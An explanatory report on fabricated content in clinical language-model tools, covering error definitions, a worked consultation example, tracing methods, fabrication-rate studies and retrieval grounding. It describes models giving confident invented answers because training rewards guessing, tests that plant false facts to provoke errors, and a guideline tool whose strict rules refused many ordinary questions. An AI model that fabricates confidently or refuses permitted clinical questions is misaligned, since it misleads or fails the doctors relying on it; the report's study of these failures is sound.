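# Fabricated outputs in clinical language models and how reviewers trace them

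## What a fabricated clinical output is and what it means to trace one

A clinical language model is a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, used in a hospital or general practice. It drafts notes from consultations, condenses patient records and answers questions about treatment. Some of what it writes has no basis in the record or in medical evidence, such as a drug nobody prescribed, a symptom the patient never had or a guideline that does not exist. Most researchers call this hallucination, but this report calls it fabrication, meaning generated content that is false or that the stated source does not support. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites studies of medical summaries in which estimates of how common it is range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Anyone judging such a tool will eventually ask where a sentence came from, and the answer depends on what they mean by "where".

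### How a language model produces text

The program first splits its input (instructions, plus a transcript, a record or a question) into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities reflect patterns in the text the developer used to train the model. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, points out in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* that medical output produced this way sounds plausible but is not guaranteed to be accurate. No step in this process checks a statement against the patient's record. A developer can add such a check, but only as a separate part of the tool.

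Bad training data is the obvious suspect when a model writes something false, but errors do not need it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that fitting a model to error-free text would still produce errors. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a pool in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities, so that a statement passes if the model rates it likelier than a fixed threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

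error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how far its probabilities are out of line with the training text, a quantity that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the initial training. The bound bites hardest on facts that follow no pattern. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and knowing other people's birthdays is no help. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Asked for Kalai's own birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three tries. The real date is in autumn.

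A patient's allergies and doses are as patternless as birthdays, but a note-taking tool has them in the transcript, so the birthday result does not directly apply. A simpler test by Kalai and colleagues is closer to the clinical case and shows that a model's output can disagree with a source in its input. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the question.

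Later rounds of training could teach a model to hold back when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues think they mostly teach it to guess. Their reason is that the usual tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A system can still avoid fabrication, for example by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be useless to doctors.

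### Why the same question gets different answers

The program usually draws each token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same request. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits of a sum. A server that handles many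 users' requests together changes that order with the size of the batch, so one doctor's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly (42 seconds against 26 in one test).

Variation between a tool's answers to the same question is a separate problem from fabrication, because a tool can give the same wrong dose every time. AutoMedica checked for variation in SmartGuideline, its tool for answering doctors' questions from guidelines, by running 1,000 clinical queries ten times each. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, most of the differences were in phrasing rather than content. The test was part of the AI Airlock, the regulator's programme for testing AI medical devices with their makers.

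Rewording a question can matter more than repeating it. SmartGuideline did well when a doctor asked for signs that indicate a need for referral in venous leg ulcer disease, but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same condition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) turns this sensitivity into a diagnostic in which the model is asked the same question in about ten equivalent wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact but applied it inconsistently. If none does, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible, and the remedy is likely to be an outside source or more training.

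### The tools and the people who review them

A consultation note-taker turns the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested one on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors from a group of fifty reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and took their starting prompts from its product, so the company was testing a tool based on its own product, though in unusual detail.

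Record summarisers work from existing documents. In a typical study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared generated summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original clinicians' notes. Philips brought a narrower tool to the Airlock, AutoImpression, which is intended for radiologists. It reads the findings in a radiology report and writes the short "impression" that other doctors rely on. In the pilot, two certified radiologists and an automated judge, a second language model, scored the impressions.

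A guideline tool such as SmartGuideline draws on published advice rather than information about the patient. Its sources are the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines, and the British National Formulary, the standard British drug reference. In the Airlock's tests, each licensed doctor received a random question and answered it with either SmartGuideline or an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which. Evaluators checked the tools' responses by hand. Some products use both kinds of source. OncoFlow, another Airlock participant, extracts facts from a breast cancer patient's pathology and radiology reports and matches them to treatment guidelines for a team meeting, so its reviewers have to check its output against both the reports and the guidelines.

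The regulator and the approved bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices for the British market, provide oversight beyond the clinicians' own checks. But MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) notes that not every AI tool in healthcare meets the definition of a medical device. When a tool doesn't, checking falls to the developer's testers, the hospital's safety officer and whoever signs the note.

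### Naming the errors

A factuality error is a generated statement that is false about the world. A faithfulness error is a generated statement that the supplied source does not support, even if it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction, to separate what the source contains from what is generally known. A sentence can have both errors or only one. For example, if a patient misremembers a dose and the note repeats it, the note is faithful to what the patient said but factually wrong.

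Other papers use the same words differently. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), "faithfulness" largely means following the user's instructions. The two reports from the Airlock pilot give conflicting definitions of faithfulness hallucinations. The workshop report describes them as outputs that are accurate but fall outside the system's intended scope or training data. The programme report defines them once as correct information that is untrue to the source material, and later as broadly correct information that refers to non-existent sources. All three Airlock definitions require the content to be more or less right. By that standard, a note recording seven days of antibiotics when the doctor said three contains no faithfulness error, although it departs from its source. The note does count as an error under the definition in the previous paragraph, so this report uses that definition.

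Reviewers who use the same definition can still disagree about what counts as support. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, give the example of a record in which a patient denies any edema (swelling from trapped fluid) and a summary in which she denies leg swelling. They class the leg swelling as a hallucinated symptom because edema can occur anywhere in the body. But a patient who denies any edema has surely denied it in her legs, so another reviewer might well accept the summary's wording.

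An omission is relevant information that was available to the tool but is missing from its output. A refusal is an explicit statement that the tool lacks the information to answer. The Airlock's tests of SmartGuideline counted refusals as omissions if the necessary information was present, even though a doctor can see a refusal but may miss a gap in a fluent summary. Kim, Gal and colleagues want expressed uncertainty kept separate from confident error for a similar reason. Of 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed with this separation, and 4 had made it in their own work. Blurred categories also distort scores. In the Philips test, the automated judge lowered the "groundedness" scores of impressions for omissions, which the radiologists treated as a matter of completeness.

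An error is major if it could change a diagnosis or a treatment decision. Asgari and colleagues add the condition "if left uncorrected" and call all other errors minor. They also classify unsupported statements by form, as invented content, denials of something relevant, guessed causes, or mixtures of unrelated topics.

The word "hallucination" is disputed. In psychiatry it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews one philosophical objection, that the model is indifferent to truth rather than mistaken about what it sees. Østergaard and Nielbo find the term imprecise and potentially stigmatising, as outlined in the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) propose the clinical metaphor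 "confabulation" instead, but *AI Hallucinations* (2024) points out that this word has ties to mental illness too. "Confabulation" also has two conflicting technical senses. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes its use for errors that fluctuate between identical runs, while Kim, Gal and colleagues use it for errors that survive every rewording. They cite a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That word describes the output, though it can suggest an intent to deceive that software lacks, and some medical authors reserve it for invented sources and documents.

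### A worked example

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a urinary infection. The consultation is invented, and its six-line transcript appears here in reported speech.

1. She has had burning pain on passing urine for three days.
2. She has had no fever.
3. Penicillin brought her out in a rash when she was a teenager.
4. She takes ramipril, 5 mg once a day.
5. The doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days.
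6. The doctor tells her to come back if she develops a fever or back pain.

The tool produces a note of four sentences.

| Generated note | Label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of burning on urination, no fever. | Supported | Lines 1 and 2 |
| Takes ramipril 5 mg daily for high blood pressure. | Unsupported but true | Line 4 gives the drug and dose, no line gives the reason; her medical record lists high blood pressure |
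| Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily prescribed for seven days. | False | Line 5 gives three days |
| To return if fever or back pain develops. | Supported | Line 6 |
| *(nothing in the note)* | Omission | Line 3, the reaction to penicillin |

The ramipril sentence is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. The tool filled in a common reason for the prescription and happened to be right, but doctors also prescribe ramipril for heart failure. The seven-day course is both kinds of error, and a major one because it changes the treatment. The missing rash is arguably worse, because the next doctor, reading only the note, could prescribe penicillin.

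### Three ways to trace a sentence

Traceability can mean the ability to follow a generated statement back to its source text, to the steps that produced it, or to the software version and inputs used to generate it. A tool can offer one of these without the others.

Tracing a sentence to the source text means looking for a passage that supports it. For the antibiotic, this leads to line 5, and the error is plain. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers checked every sentence of a note against the transcript, with software highlighting the closest matches. They then checked whether each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript had reached the note. This second check is necessary because the penicillin rash cannot be found by starting from the note. Guideline tools offer a version of source tracing when they cite the document behind an answer. However, a matching passage may itself be incorrect,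 and the model may not have drawn on it when writing the sentence.

Line 5 cannot show why the tool wrote "seven", because the answer lies in the process inside the model. OncoFlow's developers used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. For data extraction, the most influential features were distant metastasis (spread of the cancer to other organs) and HER2 status, a tumour marker that guides the choice of drug. The developers also had the model write out its reasoning, which, according to MHRA, made potential sources of error easier to trace. In the antibiotic case, such methods might show that the drug's name influenced the output more than the doctor's words did. They would not show that seven days was wrong, because they estimate what influenced the output, not whether the input supports it. The model also generates its written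 reasoning token by token, as it does the note, so that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

A log records which model version ran, with which prompt, settings and inputs. Asgari and colleagues named their exact model (GPT-4-32k-0613), fixed the temperature at 0 and the random seed at 210, published their prompts and stored each output with the details of its experiment. With records like these, a hospital that finds one seven-day error can pull every other note from the same version and check whether the errors began with an update. The log does not show whether a sentence has support or why the model wrote it, and it does not guarantee that a rerun will reproduce the error. Thinking Machines' 80 different answers all came from one prompt at temperature 0, so rerunning the consultation might well give the correct three days. The log therefore has to keep the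 note as the tool first wrote it, before the doctor's corrections.

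## How often clinical tools fabricate and why the figures disagree

Two studies of GPT-4 writing medical documents reported fabrication rates of 1.47% and 42%. The first is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole documents, and the two rates are close when expressed in the same unit. Other differences in the literature are harder to reconcile because researchers set different tasks, disagree about what to count, and sometimes plant false facts to test how a model responds. Some models also fabricate more than others.

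### Counting by the sentence

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari and colleagues at Tortus AI. People often cite it as CREOLA, the name of the software platform on which reviewers marked up the notes. The team ran 18 experiments, each using a different prompt or sequence of processing steps to produce notes from 25 mock consultations, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. The reviewers found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcript did not support and judged 84 of them (44%) to be major errors. Of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were relevant but missing from the notes, and the reviewers rated 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major.

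There were nine omissions for every fabrication, and an average note contained 3.8 omissions and 0.4 fabrications. The ratio between the two percentages is only a little over two to one because the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences and the fabrication rate is a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. A fabrication was more likely to be major than an omission was, but major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one.

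Most of the fabrications were invented content (82) or false denials (56). Asgari and colleagues worried most about the denials, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The denials tended to appear in the plan, the part of the note where colleagues and the patient read what happens next. A colleague who has only the note cannot tell that a denial is false.

The experiments behind the average also differed widely. In one, the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 fabrications, 25 of them major, in 25 notes. A setup without the extra step had produced 9 fabrications. In another series, the model filled in a fixed data structure, and the team revised the prompt over four experiments until only 3 fabrications and no major omissions remained. One experiment started from deliberately bad notes to test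 whether a second pass by the model would repair them. The 1.47% average combines setups that no hospital would use together, so it is not the error rate of any particular tool. Respan, a software vendor, lists it as a rate for real clinical summaries, although the consultations were staged and the model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the more useful number is the chance that a note contains at least one fabrication. If every sentence has the same probability p of being fabricated, and errors strike independently, then for a note of n sentences:

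chance of at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰). Counting only major fabrications (84 in 12,999 sentences, or 0.65%) lowers that chance to 23%. Notes in the Tortus experiments were shorter, averaging 29 sentences, which gives a 35% chance of at least one fabrication of any kind.

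The fabrications are probably not independent, though. More than a quarter of them came from the single experiment with the list of facts. They probably also cluster within notes, because a model bases each word on the text it has already written, and a diagnosis invented in the assessment can easily lead to an invented treatment in the plan. Clustering means the same number of errors falls into fewer notes, so the 45% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

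The published counts give a rough upper limit on how many notes contained a fabrication. The list-of-facts experiment had only 25 notes, so its 54 fabrications affected at most 25, and the other 137 fabrications affected at most 137. At most 162 of the 450 notes, or 36%, therefore contained a fabrication. In the best of the data-structure experiments, at most 3 of 25 did. Because fabrications bunch together, whoever signs a note and finds one fabricated sentence has reason to distrust the others.

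*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted whole documents, so its 42% needs no conversion. Of GPT-4's 100 summaries of emergency visits, 42% contained a fabrication, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 33% had no errors. Only 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were error-free. If the GPT-4 summaries ran to 40 sentences each, 42% would correspond to a fabrication rate of about 1.4% per sentence, almost exactly the Tortus figure. At 20 sentences it would be 2.7%. Few of the errors looked dangerous. The reviewers scored potential harm on a scale that went up to 7, and the mean was 0.57, with three errors at 4 ("Potential for permanent harm") or above.

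Longer documents are more likely to contain at least one fabrication. In 2024 the clinical AI firm Mendel had GPT-4o and Llama-3 summarise patients' medical records and, as MDedge reported, found at least one fabrication in almost every summary. Even a low rate per sentence can produce a result like this. At 1.47% per sentence, a document of 200 sentences would have a 95% chance of containing a fabrication.

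### Tools inside the hospital record

The Tortus transcripts each covered one conversation. A hospital record holds years of notes by many people, and the largest measurement of a tool that summarises such records gives a much higher rate. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the Epic records software, across a seven-hospital health system. Their August 2026 preprint covers 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

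There were too many summaries to check by hand, so the researchers built an automated detector. It splits each summary into "atomic content units", single facts such as a drug or a date, and classifies each as fabricated or not. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on 5 more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven in a summary of sixty.

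Counting facts instead of sentences does not explain why this rate is eight times the Tortus figure. If anything, it would lower the rate, because a sentence with one false fact out of four counts as one bad sentence out of one but only one bad fact out of four. The harder task probably explains part of the gap, and the detector may explain some too. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, but if 12% of facts are fabricated, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with them about 88% of the time. The true rate would be nearer 9% if the 3% of disagreements were all false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all misses. Five summaries are too few to show which kind of error was more common.

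Two other findings by Bodanki and colleagues affect how to interpret any such rate. The tool used a mean of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so the summary a researcher grades may differ in substance from the one a doctor later reads.

A smaller trial in live use reported more favorable results. Stanford University (2026) reports that its own discharge tool produced safe summaries, with rare errors, in a pilot on one patient care unit. Hughes, writing for TechTarget, adds that the pilot lasted ten weeks, involved 11 physicians and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the errors had low potential for harm. The two results are compatible because Stanford's verdict concerns danger to patients, while the 11.79% does not separate dangerous inventions from trivial ones. But with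 11 physicians, the pilot could easily have missed a rare serious error.

### Tests that plant a false fact

All of those figures describe errors that models made without provocation, but the highest rates tend to come from tests that provoke errors. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the best-known of these tests, which Mount Sinai announced in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Physicians checked the cases, and the team gave them to six models. Respan reports that the models accepted the invented detail in 65.9% of cases, often explaining it at length, and that a prompt warning them about false information cut this to 44.2%. In a follow-up, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

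These percentages measure how often a model goes wrong when it is given a falsehood. Estimating the rate in daily use also requires knowing how often requests contain falsehoods. If one request in a hundred contained an invented detail, a susceptibility of 65.9% would add about 7 fabrications per 1,000 requests. None of these studies measured how often requests contain falsehoods, but the frequency is certainly not zero, since records contain misheard drug names and old diagnoses that doctors have copied forward for years. Even without that figure, the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o shows that a newer model can be easier to mislead.

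In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite realistic medical conversations so that they led up to a misleading final question, and to write questions about published case reports that the reports could not answer. One question asked what a tumour's "CRHI" was and how it should guide treatment, although no such index exists. Sixty licensed physicians checked the benchmark's 4,695 cases. The best model, Claude-4-Sonnet, had a "hallucination rate" of 29.1%, and the worst had 59.0%.

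The hallucination rate is the share of grading criteria that a model's answers fail. Each case has about four criteria for a good answer, and an automated judge decides which ones the answer meets. In the CRHI case, the criteria were to reject the index, to avoid inventing values for it and to discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that met the first two but did not mention the kidneys would score a hallucination rate of 33% without having made anything up, and whether that omission is a fault is debatable. The benchmark can still rank models and show where they are weak (they all had trouble with made-up data and non-existent guidelines), but Claude-4-Sonnet's rate of 29.1% is not the chance that it will fabricate something in an ordinary answer.

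Kim and colleagues compared 11 models on Med-HALT, an older set of questions designed to provoke fabrication. Some of the questions are nonsense, some are multiple-choice with no correct option, and others ask for the title of a research article given only its PubMed number. The title can't be worked out from the number, and note-taking tools never have to supply it. The general-purpose models gave answers free of fabrication a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the models specialised for medicine. Kim and colleagues think broad skill with language and reasoning matters more than medical training, though the medical models they tested were also mostly small and built on older general models.

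### How much depends on the task and the model

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested five models on 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. Seven annotators with medical training marked the errors.

GPT-4o had a fabrication rate of 24.6% on the order of events, 18.7% on laboratory results and 22.0% on diagnosis. The rates for o1, which OpenAI released in the same year, were 0.25%, 0.25% and zero. This hundredfold difference between two models from one company is larger than most differences caused by counting methods, although it is based on only 20 cases. The models tended to do best on diagnosis. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising patterns than at extracting dates and details from a text. However, the journal published these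 cases between 2000 and 2018, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

Models seem to mix up details more often when a task has many similar ones. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. The researchers had trained small models further for the task, and four of them fabricated at rates of 23% to 25%. The model gave the wrong side of the body in 45% of the errors and the wrong reopened vessel in another 31%. The reports repeat "left", "right" and short vessel names such as M1 and A1 so often that a model easily combines them wrongly. These errors are among the most serious to miss, although they are about the easiest to check.

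Fabrication rates also depend on the system built around a model. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared models working alone on emergency stroke treatment with a design in which several model "agents" divide up the reasoning. Averaged over six models, the fabrication rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6% with the multi-agent design, and the omission rate fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Adding steps helped here but made results worse in the Tortus experiment with the list of facts, so developers have to test their particular design.

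### Who decides what counts

Doctors often disagree about whether a sentence is a fabrication, and about what kind. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between their annotators on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and found 0.272 for the type of error and 0.347 for its risk. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a timeline for a malnourished patient. The first annotator objected that it left out the patient's stomach bypass six years earlier, the second that it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and the third that it placed some findings at the wrong visit. The first objection is about an omission, but it was recorded as unsupported content. Giving a senior clinician the casting vote, as in the Tortus study, produces a single figure, but that figure still depends on judgement.

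*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) describes a July 2026 benchmark in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trials three times, for doctors, for patients and for insurers. The models produced 1,800 summaries in all, with instructions to use only the trial record. For the human part of the benchmark, a single annotator graded 51 summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects. Unsupported claims scored worst, with a mean of 1.55. A mean grade can't be compared directly with a percentage, but because every grade was 1, 2 or 3, this one implies that between 23 and 37 of the 51 summaries were graded 1. By this annotator's judgement, then, between 45% and 73% of the graded summaries contained a clear violation of this kind.

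Williams used an entailment check on all 1,800 summaries, in which a small language model estimates whether the trial record supports each sentence. The check was used to test a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, where the tool first searches a chosen collection (here, abstracts of research articles) and gives the model the passages it finds. The share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, this improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader would hardly notice it.

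Automated checks introduce their own errors. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a question-answering tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's own device. To test how closely different models follow a source, the developers supplied the correct passage for 2,989 questions and had an automated judge fail any answer that strayed from it. A second judge, GPT-5, sorted the failures by cause and found that some were omissions or refusals that the first judge had wrongly flagged as unfaithful. With those removed, Google's small Gemma 4 model was about twice as faithful as Gemma 3n. Using only the first judge would have produced higher fabrication rates for the same answers.

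*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that an automated check found fabrications in 40.6% of plain-language cancer summaries written by human experts and in 9.6% of scientific summaries written by a model. The experts had added background to help lay readers. This material was probably not made up, but the check counted anything missing from the source as a fabrication. The two sets of summaries also came from different collections, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people or models are more reliable.

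Comparisons with human writers are generally unreliable. Asgari and colleagues report that their best experiments had fewer errors per note than the one error and four omissions an earlier study found in clinicians' notes, but that study used different reviewers and a different definition of error. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used a fairer design, in which 22 senior physicians graded physician-written and model-written summaries of the same 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which.

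The table sets the main rates next to what each is a share of.

| Study | What the rate is a share of | Did the test provoke errors? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in consultation notes | No | 1.47% |
| Yesil Science on Bodanki and colleagues | Single facts in record summaries | No | 11.79% |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | Whole summaries | No | 42% |
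| Williams | Whole summaries, from one annotator's grades | No | 45% to 73% |
| Lu and colleagues | Criteria for a good answer that the model failed | Yes | 29.1% to 59.0% |
| Respan on Omar and colleagues | Cases with an invented detail | Yes | 65.9% |

### What is known about newer models

Many of these figures are for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to a tool that a hospital buys today. The most recent models tested for fabrication in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, and none of the studies names a model from the second half of 2026.

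Newer medical scores measure overall quality rather than how often models fabricate. Respan lists results from a test of realistic clinical work on which GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians built on the same model scored 59.0, and physicians without AI help scored 43.7. A model can beat physicians on overall quality and still occasionally invent a dose, because an average can be high despite rare, serious errors. The natural error rate has probably fallen since GPT-4, but any estimate of how far is a guess until someone repeats the sentence-by-sentence check on current models.

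### Fabrications that reached a record or a patient

The broadest evidence on errors in actual care, rather than in tests, is a survey by Kim and colleagues, which 70 people completed in late 2024. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 91.8% had encountered medical fabrications and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. An earlier version of the paper gives a lower count, with 37 people who had encountered one. The 75 people who took part included 29 researchers and only 23 physicians, although the survey is often described as one of clinicians. They encountered fabrications most often in literature reviews (38 mentions), compared with 15 mentions for diagnosis and 4 for summaries of health records. Seven people rated the impact as high or very high. The survey shows that encountering fabrications is common among users, but it provides very little evidence about what ends up in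 patients' records.

Individual reports are more concrete but hard to verify. Wael Salloum, a co-founder of Mendel, told MDedge about cases in which a patient had drug allergies but the system's summary gave "no known drug allergies", an error that could kill someone. Salloum did not say whether any doctor acted on the false summaries, and Mendel has a commercial interest in the subject.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York comes closer to showing how errors get past people. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the hospital used a generative tool inside its records system to draft summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, the doctors in training who finish these summaries, changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians. Senior physicians who read them afterwards flagged more inaccuracies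 in the AI versions, so some errors had survived the residents' check. The hospital worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human reviewers in emergency care also missed some AI errors before the discharge papers reached patients.

None of these accounts links a fabricated sentence to a patient's injury, but this is weak evidence of safety because until recently hardly anyone was looking. In a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, one of 30 medical summarisation studies analysed risks to patients, and two tested a model on data from outside the institution that developed it. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its incident-reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).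 A doctor also has to notice an error before reporting it, which is difficult because an invented allergy status looks like any other line in a signed record.

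## The view that every statement should be tied to a source

A false "no known drug allergies" would be easier to catch if the tool had to show the line of the record it came from. Many developers of clinical tools have built on that idea. They want the tool to give a supporting passage for every statement it generates, and to decline to answer when it finds none. The British developer iatroX makes this promise on its marketing page *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in healthcare*: "Every claim can be traced back to a source document".

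The main argument for tying every statement to a source is that it makes checking easier. A doctor who doubts an unsourced dose has to search the guideline or the patient's record, and failing to find it proves little because it may be somewhere else. If the source passage is attached, the doctor can compare it with the statement without knowing how the model works or trusting the company's error rate. When the tool finds no source and shows that result, the doctor will look elsewhere, which a plausible invented answer would give them no reason to do.

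Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, take the argument furthest. They would rather limit how much a model writes than try to improve its writing, because even a small change to the wording of a drug dose or a rule for calling a specialist can harm someone.

Developers can apply the rule before the model writes, by giving it passages to write from, or afterwards, by checking the draft and removing any statement a source doesn't support.

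### Finding the passages first

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to supply passages in advance. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes, in enough detail to follow each step, a university-built system that answers questions from NICE guidelines.

The first step is to build an index. The researchers downloaded 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words, and cut them at their headings into 10,195 passages. They split passages over 600 tokens and merged very short ones with a neighbour, so that each would make sense on its own. An embedding model then turned every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words.

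When a doctor asks a question, the system turns that into a vector too and compares it with every passage:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Here the a's are the numbers for the question and the b's are the numbers for the passage. In the researchers' example, a question about dissolving a leg clot through a catheter scores 0.95 against the guideline on leg clots and 0.15 against one on hormone replacement therapy. A second search matches keywords and gives rare words more weight, which helps with drug names. The system merges the two rankings, and a slower model then processes the best candidates together with the question and ranks them again. The top ten go to the model that writes the answer.

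In tests with 7,901 questions, the search ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time. Those figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice, because a language model wrote each question from the passage that answered it, and a hurried doctor's wording would match less closely. Even with these questions, the search left the right passage out of the top ten about 70 times.

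A single prompt covers how the model should write its answer, cite sources and decline to answer. It contains the question and the ten passages, with instructions to use only this material, keep any links in the passages and invent none. If the passages don't contain an answer, the model should reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." A language model can fail to follow such instructions.

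On 70 questions, an automated judge found that 99.5% of what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote was supported by the passages it was given, 64.7 percentage points more than when it answered without them. Part of that gain comes from the measure, because an answer written without the passages can be correct and still include things they don't contain. Seven NHS clinicians then graded the answers to the same questions. On average, each clinician rated three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's unsafe.

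So a model that almost never strayed from its sources still gave an unsafe answer to about one in 23 questions. An answer can be unsafe because of what it leaves out. The leg-clot guideline suggests the catheter treatment only when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, but the patient in the illustration had had symptoms for a month. An answer that repeated the recommendation without its time limit could pass a lenient check for support and still mislead the doctor.

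### SmartGuideline's trial

AutoMedica built SmartGuideline on the same plan. Its collection contains NICE's guidelines, clinical summaries and patient leaflets, plus selected drug entries from the British National Formulary (BNF). According to the MHRA's workshop report, the method is called Tree-anchored Graph-RAG and searches a structured network of this material. The method is proprietary, so outsiders have only this outline. The tool cites the documents behind each answer and gives no answer when it finds nothing relevant.

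MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how AutoMedica tested two versions against ChatGPT-4o.

| Test | Tool | Answers | Fabrications | Refusals and missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| First version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

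The 35 refusals came largely from strict safety rules, which made the first version handle small changes in wording poorly. That version also searched only NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about prescribing or side effects. It improved once AutoMedica added drug data. Whether avoiding fabrication justifies such refusals is a separate dispute.

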